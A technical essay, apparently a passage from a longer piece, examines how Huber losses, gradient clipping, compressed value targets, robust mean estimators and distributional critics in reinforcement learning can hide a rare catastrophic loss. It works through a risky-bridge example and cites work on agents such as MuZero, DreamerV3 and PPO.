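The Huber loss applied to average errors still treats the starting state's true value, about −10, as the correct answer. Its advantage is how it spreads the unavoidable inaccuracy over the 50 states. With κ = 1 and a separate value for each state, the usual method would set the starting state only about 0.01 below its value without the disaster. This result is therefore not evidence that a Huber loss copes with rare disasters. The scores are also averages over states, so a score can be good even when there is a large error in the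 starting state, which matters most to an agent deciding whether to enter.

In other experiments, Patterson and colleagues gave h the same features as the value estimate. They prove that the squared and Huber versions then have the same solution, so any benefit from the Huber loss must come from how training reaches that solution. In their tests, the Huber versions often worked with a wider range of learning rates.

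### A cliff where the agent may slip

The group bases its argument that ranking actions correctly is enough on a cliff world, where each step carries a penalty of 1. A step off the edge carries a penalty of 1,000 and sends the agent back to the start. QRC-Huber learned this task well, while the same algorithm with a squared loss did poorly. The result supports the group's claim that a large penalty can spoil a network's estimates elsewhere. But in this task, a step off the edge always has the same outcome.

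Now suppose the agent may slip. The route along the edge takes five steps and a route further inland takes seven. On each edge step, the agent has a 0.001 probability of slipping, which incurs a loss of 1,000 and ends the episode. The edge route then has an expected return of about −10, compared with −7 for the inland route. If the loss were only 100, the edge route would have an expected return of about −5.5 and would be the better choice, so the correct ranking depends on the size of the loss.

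A critic that applies the Huber loss to sampled errors with κ = 1 values the edge route at −5.005, so the agent walks along the edge. The agent goes inland only if κ exceeds about 400. A critic that applies the loss to average errors, with a separate value for each state, learns the correct value of −10, so the agent goes inland. The paper's method therefore works in this example, even though its argument fails here. The method is less certain to work in a small network, because it may leave a large error in the few states beside the cliff, and an error of 3 is enough to change the route.

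### Comparisons with squared error

In the largest comparison, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to control simulated bodies, such as a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". They varied more than 50 design choices, including the critic's loss. They recommend against the Huber loss, which did worse than squared error in all five environments and at every threshold they tried.

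In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) found that DQN did much better with squared error than with the Huber loss on a set of small tasks, sometimes well enough to beat Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six later improvements. They then tested both losses on 60 Atari games with two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights, and the results were mixed. Squared error with the newer optimiser, Adam, clearly beat the original pairing of the Huber loss with RMSProp. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error, which may explain why DQN's designers chose it.

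We can learn little about rare disasters from these results. As Obando-Ceron and Castro point out, Atari agents usually train on clipped rewards, so most outliers are removed before the loss is computed. With rewards clipped at 1, an agent would value the bridge at 0.998 under squared error and 0.999 under a Huber loss with κ = 1. The simulated bodies had no such clip, but Andrychowicz and colleagues tested each policy on 100 episodes at a time, which would miss a one-in-a-thousand disaster nine times out of ten. The studies do show that many standard tasks don't need the Huber loss for stable training, so a designer who worries about rare losses may be able to drop it without making training unstable.

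The Huber loss remains common in new agents. *D-SPEAR* (2026), a method for training robots to handle objects, uses it with a threshold of 0.1 to make the critic less sensitive to rare large TD errors. At this threshold, a one-in-a-thousand event, however bad, can lower the learned value of an otherwise predictable state by only 0.0001.

How the agent selects its training data can reverse this effect. Many agents store past steps and replay those with large TD errors more often, which is called prioritised sampling. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that uses the Huber loss to remove the bias this causes. Under the Huber loss, all large errors produce gradients of the same size. If the agent replays each step with a probability proportional to the size of its error, the total effect of a large error on learning is proportional to the error,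 as with squared error and uniform sampling.

On the bridge, a Huber loss with κ = 1 and fully proportional sampling learns a value of −0.001, the true mean. With weaker prioritisation, where the probability of replay grows with the square root of the error, the learned value is about 0.90 and the agent crosses. Both figures assume that the stored errors are up to date and that the agent has experienced a fall. *D-SPEAR* also samples its critic's data by error size, so its threshold alone does not determine what the critic learns.

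Some newer work looks for losses that depend less on large errors but still learn the mean. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) separate the measure used to judge value estimates from the loss used to train them. They prove that a low mean absolute error is a better guide to a good policy than a low mean squared error. For training, they recommend forms of cross-entropy, which is normally used to train networks to predict probabilities, rather than absolute error, which would lead the network to learn medians.

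Binary cross-entropy works on targets y between 0 and 1, and its loss for an estimate v is −y log v − (1 − y) log(1 − v). The expected loss is lowest when v is the mean of y. If we rescale the bridge's rewards so that a fall is 0 and a safe crossing is 1, the critic learns 0.999, which converts back to −0.001. The agent should then take the detour, although the two routes differ by only 0.0005 on this scale, so the network has to be very precise. Ayoub and colleagues report that such losses can beat squared error when the critic is a linear function of its inputs.

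### Gradient clipping and skewed noise

Gradient clipping can produce the same bias as the Huber loss. If a critic consists of one adjustable number and learns by squared error from one outcome at a time, the gradient is the error, and clipping it at c is identical to using a Huber loss with κ = c. In a network, the gradient also depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight, so a single limit on the gradient acts like a different κ in each state. In experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, gradient clipping improved results slightly, and the exact limit hardly mattered.

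Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how much accuracy it can cost. When the gradient involves no chance, clipping shortens the steps but keeps their direction, so training still reaches the right answer, only later. This is what happened in the doomed state. With random gradients, training may settle in the wrong place, and smaller steps do not help. Up to a constant factor, the average unclipped gradient there can be as large as

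min(σ, σ²/c)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Koloskova and colleagues prove that no better general guarantee exists.

Their proof uses a lottery with two unequally likely outcomes, which they place 2c apart when c is large. The bridge's outcomes are 1,001 apart, so it matches their worst case at c ≈ 500. With this limit the critic settles at about 0.5, half a point above the true mean, and the agent is indifferent between the two routes. The bias disappears once c exceeds the largest possible error, which here is about 1,000. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping and Additive Noise* (2026) similarly guarantees that if the noise has a fixed maximum and the limit is large enough relative to it, the average clipped gradient still points in a direction that reduces the loss.

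Larger batches can reduce the bias, as in the earlier example with 1,000 crossings, but only if the agent averages the gradients before clipping. Differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data, has to clip each example's gradient before averaging. Koloskova and colleagues show that it therefore has the same unavoidable bias at any batch size.

Skewed noise makes clipping harmful. If errors of every size are equally likely above and below the estimate, clipping cuts both sides equally and the mean doesn't change. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) reports that gradients on real datasets tend to be roughly symmetric, so clipping them causes little bias. The exceptions it names include distributions with several peaks of very unequal size. The bridge is an extreme example, with one peak at 1 and another, 999 times smaller,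 at −1000. Evidence that clipping is harmless on ordinary data therefore doesn't show that it is harmless in tasks with rare disasters.

Even with skewed noise, clipping can improve accuracy for a while. In *Clipped or Unclipped?*, Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict clicks on items in an online shop. The logs came from a system that favoured some items, but the model had to predict clicks for a system that picked items at random. To correct for the difference, they gave extra weight, up to 12,500, to items that the first system had rarely shown. A few examples therefore produced very large gradients.

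They chose a clipping limit on separate validation runs and kept it fixed. They compared the methods by the error that each stayed below in 95 per cent of runs. At the training length they had chosen the limit for, this error was 37 per cent lower with clipping than without. After about 34 million training examples, it was 89 per cent higher with clipping. The unclipped model had averaged out more of its noise by then, while the clipped one was probably still converging on the wrong answer.

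The same reversal happens on the bridge. The average of N unclipped crossings has a standard error of 31.6/√N, while the Huber mean with κ = 1 is off by 1 however long training lasts. Below about 1,000 crossings, the Huber estimate is typically closer to the true mean; above that, the plain average is. With the Huber estimate, the bridge looks like the better choice at every N. In a simplified setting, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that increasing the limit with the length of the run can remove the lasting bias.

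## What squashed value targets do to large losses

Some agents receive every reward at full size but store their values on a compressed scale. Pohlen and colleagues use the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

with ε = 0.01. It turns a value of 1 into 0.42, 100 into 10.05 and −1,000 into −40.6. Because h always rises, the agent can convert any stored value back with the inverse function h⁻¹. The term εz limits the errors this conversion can cause. Without it, a small error in a large stored value could become a huge one in ordinary units. With it, the conversion multiplies an error by at most 1/ε = 100.

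To update a stored value, the critic converts the next state's value back to ordinary units, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the sum:

target = h(r + γh⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

Here Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state. The transformed Bellman operator replaces each stored value with the average of its targets. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 forever and γ is 0.99. The true value is 100, which the critic stores as 10.05. Its target is h(1 + 0.99 × 100), which is also 10.05, so the correct value does not change.

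Compression makes large losses less disruptive. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, one fall lowers a bridge estimate of 1 to about −19 instead of −99, and recovery takes 29 safe crossings instead of 51.

Pohlen and colleagues' larger agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. On a subset of six, a smaller version without the compression h still trained stably but scored much worse. Pop-Art, which rescales linearly and so doesn't change which average is larger, also did worse than h in their set-up. Pohlen and colleagues suggest this was because their training data included expert play, so large rewards reached the network before Pop-Art's running statistics had adjusted.

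### The step that fails under chance

Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if h is linear or if the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same reward and next state. Let Y be the uncompressed target, computed from the true optimal values. The true value of an action is the average of its targets, E[Y], so the critic ought to store h(E[Y]). The operator gives it E[h(Y)] instead. The proof therefore needs

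E[h(Y)] = h(E[Y])

If Y can take only one value, both sides are h of that value. If Y depends on chance and h is curved, the two sides usually differ. On the bridge, the right-hand side is h(−0.001), or about −0.0005. The left-hand side is

0.999 × 0.4242 − 0.001 × 40.64 = 0.383

which converts back to 0.89. The detour's reward never varies, so its value is still 0.5, and the agent crosses the bridge even though nothing clipped its rewards.

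A stronger compression is the symmetric logarithm, or symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

It turns the penalty for a fall into −6.9 and values the bridge at 0.985.

Pohlen and colleagues note that their operator may settle on the wrong values under chance. They can prove that it settles at all only for discount factors below about 0.02, and they train at 0.999. Their agent also applies a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 to the compressed errors. A fall produces a compressed error of about 41, so the Huber loss removes most of what was left of it, and the bridge's value rises to 0.997. (The agent also replays large errors more often, which could offset some of this.)

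Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error in the values generally differs between actions, because each action has its own distribution of outcomes. For example, the bridge's value is too high by 0.89, while the detour's is exact. An agent that picks the action with the highest value can therefore pick the wrong one, which couldn't happen if the error were the same for every action.

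### A preference for gambling over losses

Both functions are concave for gains and convex for losses, so each extra point won or lost changes the output less than the one before. An agent that averages outcomes on this scale avoids gambles over gains and seeks them over losses.

Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, give an example with gains, in which only the value of the next state is compressed. A safe action leads to a state worth 1. A gamble leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the episode, so before compression it is worth twice as much on average. With the compression √(v + 1) − 1, which is h without the εz term, the safe action is worth 0.41. For p = 0.01, the gamble has a 1 per cent chance of 200 and is worth only 0.13, so the agent chooses the safe action.

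The preference reverses for losses. An agent that uses h chooses a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 over a certain loss of 100, although the gamble loses 200 on average. An agent that uses symlog would take the gamble even if the chance of losing 1,000 were 66 per cent.

Compressing value targets preserves some of the influence of a disaster's size, unlike a Huber loss with a small threshold. An agent that learns the mean would take the detour if the penalty for a fall exceeded 499. With h, the penalty would have to exceed about 9,700, and with symlog it would have to be a 125-digit number.

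The chance of a fall matters more. On the bridge with the fraying rope, where the danger emerges in stages, the values of going on are:

| State | Chance of a fall | True mean | Huber loss, κ = 1 | h, ε = 0.01 | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.985 |
| Rope frayed | 0.01 | −9.01 | 0.989 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Plank cracked | 0.1 | −99.1 | 0.889 | −19.2 | −0.07 |

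If the agent can turn back for 0.5, it does so at the cracked plank with either compressed critic, but not with the Huber-loss critic. Compression is therefore most dangerous when the agent must commit while the disaster is still very unlikely.

### Averaging in ordinary units first

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes a way to learn the mean on a logarithmic scale. The critic first moves a fraction β of the way from its current value towards the new target in ordinary units. It then compresses the result and moves its stored value towards that. When β is small, the first move covers a stretch of the logarithmic curve so short that it is almost straight, so averaging the compressed values distorts the mean very little. Because negative numbers have no real logarithm, the critic learns gains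 and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains.

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that this method reaches the correct values if β shrinks to zero. In a test on a 50-state chain, where moves went the wrong way a quarter of the time, the error never came close to zero when β was 1.

Their Atari agent keeps β at 0.1, which is too large for the bridge. At that value, a loss of 1,000 still produces a jump of 100, which the logarithm compresses. With these settings, the agent estimates the expected loss from falling at about 0.002 instead of 1, so it crosses. It would take the detour only if β were about 0.001.

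### Predicting probabilities for value bins

A critic can also divide the range of possible values into bins and predict a probability for each, much as categorical distributional agents do. Two-hot encoding represents a target by splitting a weight of 1 between the two nearest bins. For example, a target of 3.7 puts 0.3 on the bin at 3 and 0.7 on the bin at 4. The critic trains with cross-entropy, which is lowest when its probabilities equal these weights averaged over the targets.

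To choose an action, the agent needs a single number, and it can get one in two ways. If it averages the bins on the compressed scale and then converts the result, it gets the same 0.89 or 0.985 as before. If it converts each bin to ordinary units and then averages, it gets the mean. Suppose that two neighbouring bins stand for −900 and −1,100. A fall puts half its weight on each, so the critic learns a probability of 0.0005 for both. Together they contribute −1 to the average, and the bridge's value is −0.001. (The split between the bins must also use ordinary units, or a small error remains.)

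This keeps training stable without discarding the size of the loss. The gradient for each bin's score is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, however bad the fall is. The agent accounts for the size of the loss only afterwards, when it multiplies each probability by its bin's value. But small probabilities have to be accurate, because if the critic puts the chance of a fall at less than half its true value, the bridge looks better than the detour.

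### MuZero and DreamerV3

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which plans using a model of its environment learned from experience. On Atari, MuZero compresses rewards and values with h (ε = 0.001) and predicts them using 601 bins. It averages on the compressed scale and then converts the result back, so it would value the bridge at about 0.91. Planning does not correct this, because the learned model gives only one next state for each action and so does not represent the fall as a separate outcome. In board games, MuZero learns to predict the final result using squared error and no compression.

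MuZero can still learn to avoid a huge loss if the loss is predictable. In Asterix, where the score reset takes away 1,000,000 points, it averaged 998,425 points over 1,000 episodes, so almost every episode must have ended just short of the reset. Its bins reach only to about ±58,700 points, but even the capped loss is far larger than any normal reward in the game. The reset depends on the score rather than chance, so this result fits Pohlen and colleagues' theorem.

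DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, also learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. In the first version of the paper, the critic averages 255 evenly spaced bins on the symlog scale and then converts the result to ordinary units. Hafner and colleagues say that the critic predicts the expected return, but with this formula it would value the bridge at 0.985. In the revised version, the bins are spaced exponentially in ordinary units and the critic averages them there, so it can learn the true mean. The paper also specifies the order for adding up the bins, because rounding errors matter when their values span many orders of magnitude.

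The same choice affects DreamerV3's reward predictions. If its model cannot distinguish a coming fall from a safe crossing, the first version predicts a reward of 0.985 for the bridge, so the imagined experience contains no disaster for the critic to learn from.

Some agents still use compression on its own. The Atari agent in *Agent57* (2020) uses the transformed Bellman operator throughout. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as a representative agent and lists "symlog-based prediction targets" among the features that stabilise it. That description fits both versions, so a reader would have to check the code to see whether the critic learns the mean.

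### PPO with DreamerV3's techniques

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added symlog, two-hot encoding and several other parts of DreamerV3 to PPO and tested the result on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. On Atari with clipped rewards, the additions made little difference. With raw rewards, the additions recovered most of the performance that PPO loses without clipping, though plain PPO with clipping still did slightly better. Symlog accounted for most of the gain. On the control tasks, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, the modified agent did worse than plain PPO.

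Sullivan and colleagues found that two-hot encoding hurt performance in nearly every test. Without symlog, they spread 255 bins evenly between −15,000 and 15,000 on Atari with raw rewards. This encoding preserves the mean, but the bins are about 118 points apart, so changing a value from 0.5 to 1 moves less than half a per cent of the probability from one bin to the next. With symlog, their critic averages on the compressed scale, as in the first version of DreamerV3.

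That critic would value the bridge at 0.985, but the agent would still take the detour. PPO scores each action by the rewards that followed it minus V, the critic's value for the starting state, rather than by comparing the critic's values for the actions. The advantages average −0.001 − V for the bridge and 0.5 − V for the detour. V is the same for both routes, so an error in V does not affect the difference between them.

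The critic's error matters when the fall comes long after the decision. PPO usually blends later rewards with the critic's estimates, and under a common setting an outcome n steps away has a weight of only 0.95ⁿ. If the agent doesn't learn whether it will fall until about 14 or more steps after stepping onto the bridge, the critic's overestimate outweighs the observed falls and the agent crosses.

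Other agents compress the return before computing the advantage. In *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018) used h this way in A3C, an older algorithm that also trains a policy alongside a critic, and they report that it improved performance on Atari with raw rewards. But by their formula, the bridge's average advantage is 0.383 − V and the detour's is 0.230 − V, so this agent would cross the bridge even if the fall came immediately.

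## Robust estimates of the mean and when they are safe

A critic with a fixed clip, a fixed Huber threshold or a compressed target can settle on the wrong value for the bridge no matter how long it trains. Some statistical estimators also limit the influence of extreme data but converge to the true mean as data accumulate.

Suppose a fall gives a reward of −400 instead of −1,000. The bridge then has a mean reward of 0.599 and is the better route. An agent that knows the detour gives a reward of 0.5 starts on the bridge and stays there while its average reward is above 0.5. The probability that it falls within its first 801 crossings is 55 per cent. If it does, the average drops below 0.5 and the agent switches permanently to the detour, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

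Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey estimators that are less sensitive to extreme samples. They judge an estimator by the error it exceeds with probability at most δ. For n samples with standard deviation σ, the guaranteed error of the plain average is about σ/√(δn), while the best robust estimator achieves about σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n). The plain average's guaranteed error is about three times as large when δ is 1 per cent, and about 190 times as large when δ is one in a million. An agent that compares many actions over many steps needs a small δ, because each comparison is another chance of error.

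The advantage is greatest when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Stock returns and delays in computer networks are standard examples. The theory also covers the heavy-tailed distributions that have infinite variance. The bridge's variance is finite, about 1,001, so the simpler formulas below apply.

### Three estimators on the bridge

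The truncated mean replaces any reward beyond a threshold with zero and averages the result. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, let the threshold grow with the sample number t:

B_t = √(u·t / log(1/δ))

Here u is an upper bound on the average squared reward, about 1,001 for the bridge. With δ = 0.01, the threshold reaches 1,000 after about 4,600 crossings, by which time the agent has probably fallen four or five times. Those early falls still count as zero, but every later one counts in full. The average over n crossings is then typically −0.001 + 4,600/n, which drops below the detour's 0.5 after about 9,200 crossings.

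The threshold grows at this rate so that it excludes a loss only for as long as the agent could plausibly have never seen it. If a loss of size L has probability p, then u is roughly pL², and the threshold reaches L after log(1/δ)/p samples. By then, the probability of having seen no such loss is about δ. No estimator can avoid this delay. Lugosi and Mendelson prove this with two lotteries that almost always pay 0, one of which occasionally pays c and the other −c. The two lotteries produce identical data until the rare outcome appears.

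The guarantee for the truncated mean also includes a margin of error, 4√(u log(1/δ)/n). After 4,600 crossings the margin is still about 4, so the range around the estimate of 1 includes the true mean of −0.001. An agent crosses the bridge if it looks only at the estimate, but takes the detour if it judges each route by the low end of its range.

Median-of-means splits the data into k groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With m samples in a group, the group's average lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half the groups are, which has a probability of at most e^(−k/8). Keeping that probability below δ = 0.01 requires 37 groups. On the bridge, a group needs about 693 crossings to have an even chance of containing a fall, so with 37 groups the median typically stays at exactly 1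 until the agent has made about 25,600 crossings, then jumps to about −0.44. With groups of only 100 crossings, the median is 1 however many groups there are.

Adaptive Huber regression uses the Huber loss with a threshold that grows with the number of observations, n. Sun, Zhou and Fan show in *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) that when the variance is finite, the threshold should grow in proportion to √n. A simple choice is σ√(n/log(1/δ)). For the bridge, this threshold passes the break-even value of 499.5 after about 1,150 crossings. The method refits all the data with the current threshold, so early falls regain their influence as the threshold grows.

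| Estimator, δ = 0.01 | What grows with the data | Crossings before the bridge's value typically drops below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Huber regression | threshold for errors | 1,150 |
| Truncated mean | threshold for rewards | 9,200 |
| Median-of-means | size of each group | 25,600 |
| Huber loss, κ = 1 | nothing | never |

Sun and colleagues prove that the bias from the Huber loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/τ, where τ is the threshold. *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (Feng and Wu, 2020) likewise concludes that the threshold has to adapt to the sample size and to how heavy the tail is.

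Catoni's estimator, also in the survey, resembles the symlog compression used in some agents. It passes each error through a logarithmic curve, but first shrinks the errors by a factor that grows with n, so with more data they fall on the nearly straight part of the curve. After 4,600 crossings, a fall already counts at about 87 per cent of its size.

These methods require some advance knowledge of the tail. Suppose a designer watches a thousand crossings without a fall and concludes that u is 1. The truncated mean's threshold then takes 4.6 million crossings to reach 1,000, and the agent ignores about 4,600 falls before that point. Unlike a fixed cap, the threshold does eventually get there. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) presents a version of median-of-means that doesn't need a bound like u, but it works only for symmetric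 rewards, and the bridge's rewards are extremely lopsided.

### Growing thresholds in reinforcement learning

Bubeck and colleagues applied these estimators to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several options and there is only one state. Their agent picks the option whose estimate plus margin of error is highest, so it keeps trying an option until it has enough data to rule that option out. For ten million choices between the bridge and the detour, their bound for the truncated mean allows about two million crossings, and so about 2,000 falls. The bound limits the average loss during learning but does not make learning safe, so an agent that learns this way needs a simulator or a disaster it can recover from repeatedly. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026) uses the truncated mean with the same kind of growing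 threshold for several agents that choose together.

Zhuang and Sui (2021) extended the idea to problems with many states in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Their version of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by TD updates, sets a reward to zero if it exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. They prove that the algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy grows at close to the slowest possible rate.

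They also built a deep version, Heavy-DQN, and tested it on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With heavy-tailed noise added to the rewards, Heavy-DQN quickly found a near-optimal policy, while agents with no clipping or with a fixed clip at ±5 settled on worse ones. The noise was symmetric, so the test is little guide to one-sided disasters. With the settings that worked best on MountainCar, a loss of 1,000 would start to count only after about 94,000 visits to the same state and action, by which time the agent would have fallen about 94 times.

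Truncation around zero also means that the truncated mean at first discards a reward that is always 1,000. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, avoid this with adaptive Huber regression, which measures errors from the current estimate. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Their threshold rises as the agent gathers data about similar situations, so it stays low in situations the agent has rarely met. They prove that when rewards have finite variance, the method achieves the same order of performance as with bounded rewards, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

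Their algorithm has to go through all its past data at every step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, obtained a guarantee of the same order for bandits, using an update that needs only the latest observation. They also explain that median-of-means is hard to use outside bandits because the same choice must be repeated many times to fill the groups, and an agent in a large environment may never see the same situation twice.

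In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) modify TD learning itself so that the critic skips any update whose gradient is longer than a limit b_t, which grows with the number of steps t. If the rewards have a finite variance, b_t can be √(u·t), where u now bounds the average squared gradient, or t if the learning rate also decreases over time. On the bridge, the critic would stop skipping updates from falls after about 1,000 steps with either choice. Cayci and Eryilmaz prove that the critic's error shrinks at the same rate as for ordinary TD learning with bounded rewards, if a linear critic can represent the true values.

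Their experiments resemble the bridge case more closely than Zhuang and Sui's do, because the noise was skewed. In two problems with 256 states, a typical reward was about 4 below its mean, and occasional enormous gains made up the difference. Ordinary TD learning often ended with huge errors, while the robust version did well in every run. At their discount factor of 0.9, a critic that learned medians would have undervalued each state by about 42. The robust version's results are good evidence that a growing limit can keep training stable without losing a rare, one-sided outcome. The guarantee is weaker when the agent also has to improve its policy. Halving the error can then take up to 64 times as much data, even with a finite variance.

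### Outliers in PPO's gradients

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) asked in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* whether PPO's clips are a form of robust statistics. They removed three of them: the clip on probability ratios, gradient clipping, and a clip that keeps the critic's new estimates close to its old ones. Across eight simulated control tasks, the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. On the first update from each batch of data, the outliers came from the advantages, mostly negative ones. On later updates, extreme probability ratios made the tails even heavier.

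Garg and colleagues then replaced all three clips with a geometric median-of-means, which splits a batch into groups, averages the gradients in each, and takes the point with the smallest total distance to those averages. The resulting agent came close to standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks but did not beat it.

On the bridge, this replacement would have the same fault as a fixed threshold. If a batch of 2,048 crossings is split into eight groups of 256, each group has a 23 per cent chance of containing a fall. Most groups therefore usually contain none, and the median mainly reflects those groups. Later batches use groups of the same size, so the groups never reach the 693 crossings they would need. The error guarantee for the geometric median holds within each batch, but the bias does not average out over many batches.

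Garg and colleagues also clipped the negative advantages directly, with a limit tuned for each of the eight tasks, and performance improved on five. In these tasks the critic tended to overrate the actions that ended up with negative advantages, so some of the outliers reflected its errors. On the bridge, the large negative advantages come from falls, and any limit tighter than about 499 would make the agent cross.

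### Disaster or faulty reading

The guarantees above assume that every recorded reward is real. Suppose the bridge is perfectly safe and always gives a reward of 1, but a faulty sensor reports −1000 once in a thousand crossings. The data have the same distribution as those from the dangerous bridge. The true mean is 1 in one case and −0.001 in the other, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of them, however many crossings it is based on. The same problem arises if the false readings come from a software bug or a faulty reward model.

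Sun and colleagues study robustness to heavy tails, which they distinguish from robustness to contamination, where some of the data come from a different source. The mean should include real extreme values but not contaminated ones. A growing threshold eventually stops limiting either kind, while a low fixed cap limits both.

The trimmed mean, which cuts off the most extreme values at each end, can be used to handle heavy tails or to remove false readings, depending on how much it trims. Lugosi and Mendelson's version for heavy tails sets the cut-off at roughly the 36th most extreme value when δ = 0.01, whatever the sample size, so the trimmed share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. To remove false readings that make up 0.1 per cent of the data, it would have to keep trimming at least that share, which would also remove real disasters of the same frequency.

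If the agent assigns probability q to the falls being real, crossing is worth 1 − 1.001q on average, so it should take the detour when q is above about one half. If the reported loss is a million instead of 1,000, that threshold drops to one in 2,000. The worse a reading is, then, the more certain the agent should be that it is an error before discarding it, whereas an outlier filter discards the worst readings most readily.

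*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result about rewards that a fault distorts in particular states. In one of its examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every possible world there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the distortion changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, yet whatever earns a high true reward in one earns a low one in the other. Without further assumptions, every policy's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

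Outside knowledge can distinguish a real fall from a sensor fault. Everitt and colleagues consider states, such as a laboratory, that designers have made almost certainly free of corruption. If the bridge's sensor gives 10,000 readings there without a single −1000, a fault rate of one in a thousand is very unlikely, because a sensor with that rate would do this only about once in 22,000 tries. This assumes that the sensor is no more likely to fail on the bridge than in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues also recommend learning about a state's reward from sources outside that state. For the bridge, this could be a second sensor on the riverbank. If each sensor fails independently once in a thousand crossings, both report a false fall only once in a million, so a fall that both report is almost certainly real.

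Their other remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the highest. It helps when genuinely good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones. It protects against falsely high rewards, like the one in the shower, but gives the agent no way to check whether a report of −1000 is true.

Methods designed to correct faulty rewards automatically build such knowledge into their assumptions. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, divide the range of rewards into intervals. They train a classifier to predict which interval a reading will fall in, given the state, the action and the next state, and treat the most likely interval as the correct one. Their methods were the best or within 5 per cent of the best in 44 of 48 test settings.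 When the next state shows the agent in the river, the most common reading is −1000, so this approach could in principle treat that loss as real. But when the range of rewards is unknown, they set it from the 1st to the 99th percentile of recent readings to exclude outliers, and a loss that occurs once in a thousand crossings lies outside that range.

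## What distributional reinforcement learning records of the tail

The critics described so far summarise each action with one number. A distributional critic instead estimates how likely each possible return is. Ideally, it would store the full distribution for the bridge, a 99.9 per cent chance of +1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of −1000. In practice, it can store only an approximation, and the common approximations can leave out a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

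### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent on a rule that extends TD learning's value target from single numbers to whole distributions, the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. =ᴰ means both sides have the same distribution. To apply the rule, the critic takes the return distribution for each possible next state, multiplies the returns by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to their probabilities. If the agent hits the water one step after the rope snaps, the state in which the rope has snapped has a return of −1000 with certainty, and that return carries back to the previous state with a probability of 0.001.

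For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues prove that repeating this step converges to the true distributions from any starting guess. When the agent is also improving its policy, only the means are guaranteed to converge. If the detour's reward were −0.001, exactly the bridge's mean, tiny changes in the estimates could switch the agent between the two routes. The distributions for earlier states would then alternate between including and excluding the disaster, while their means stayed the same.

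### C51 and its fixed range of returns

The agent that Bellemare and colleagues built, C51, describes every distribution with 51 fixed returns called atoms. They are evenly spaced from −10 to 10, so neighbours are 0.4 apart, and the network gives each atom a probability. After a step with reward r, training goes as follows:

1. For each atom z in the next state's distribution, compute r + γz.
2. Move any result outside [−10, 10] to the nearest end.
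3. Split the atom's probability between the two atoms nearest to the result, as in two-hot encoding.
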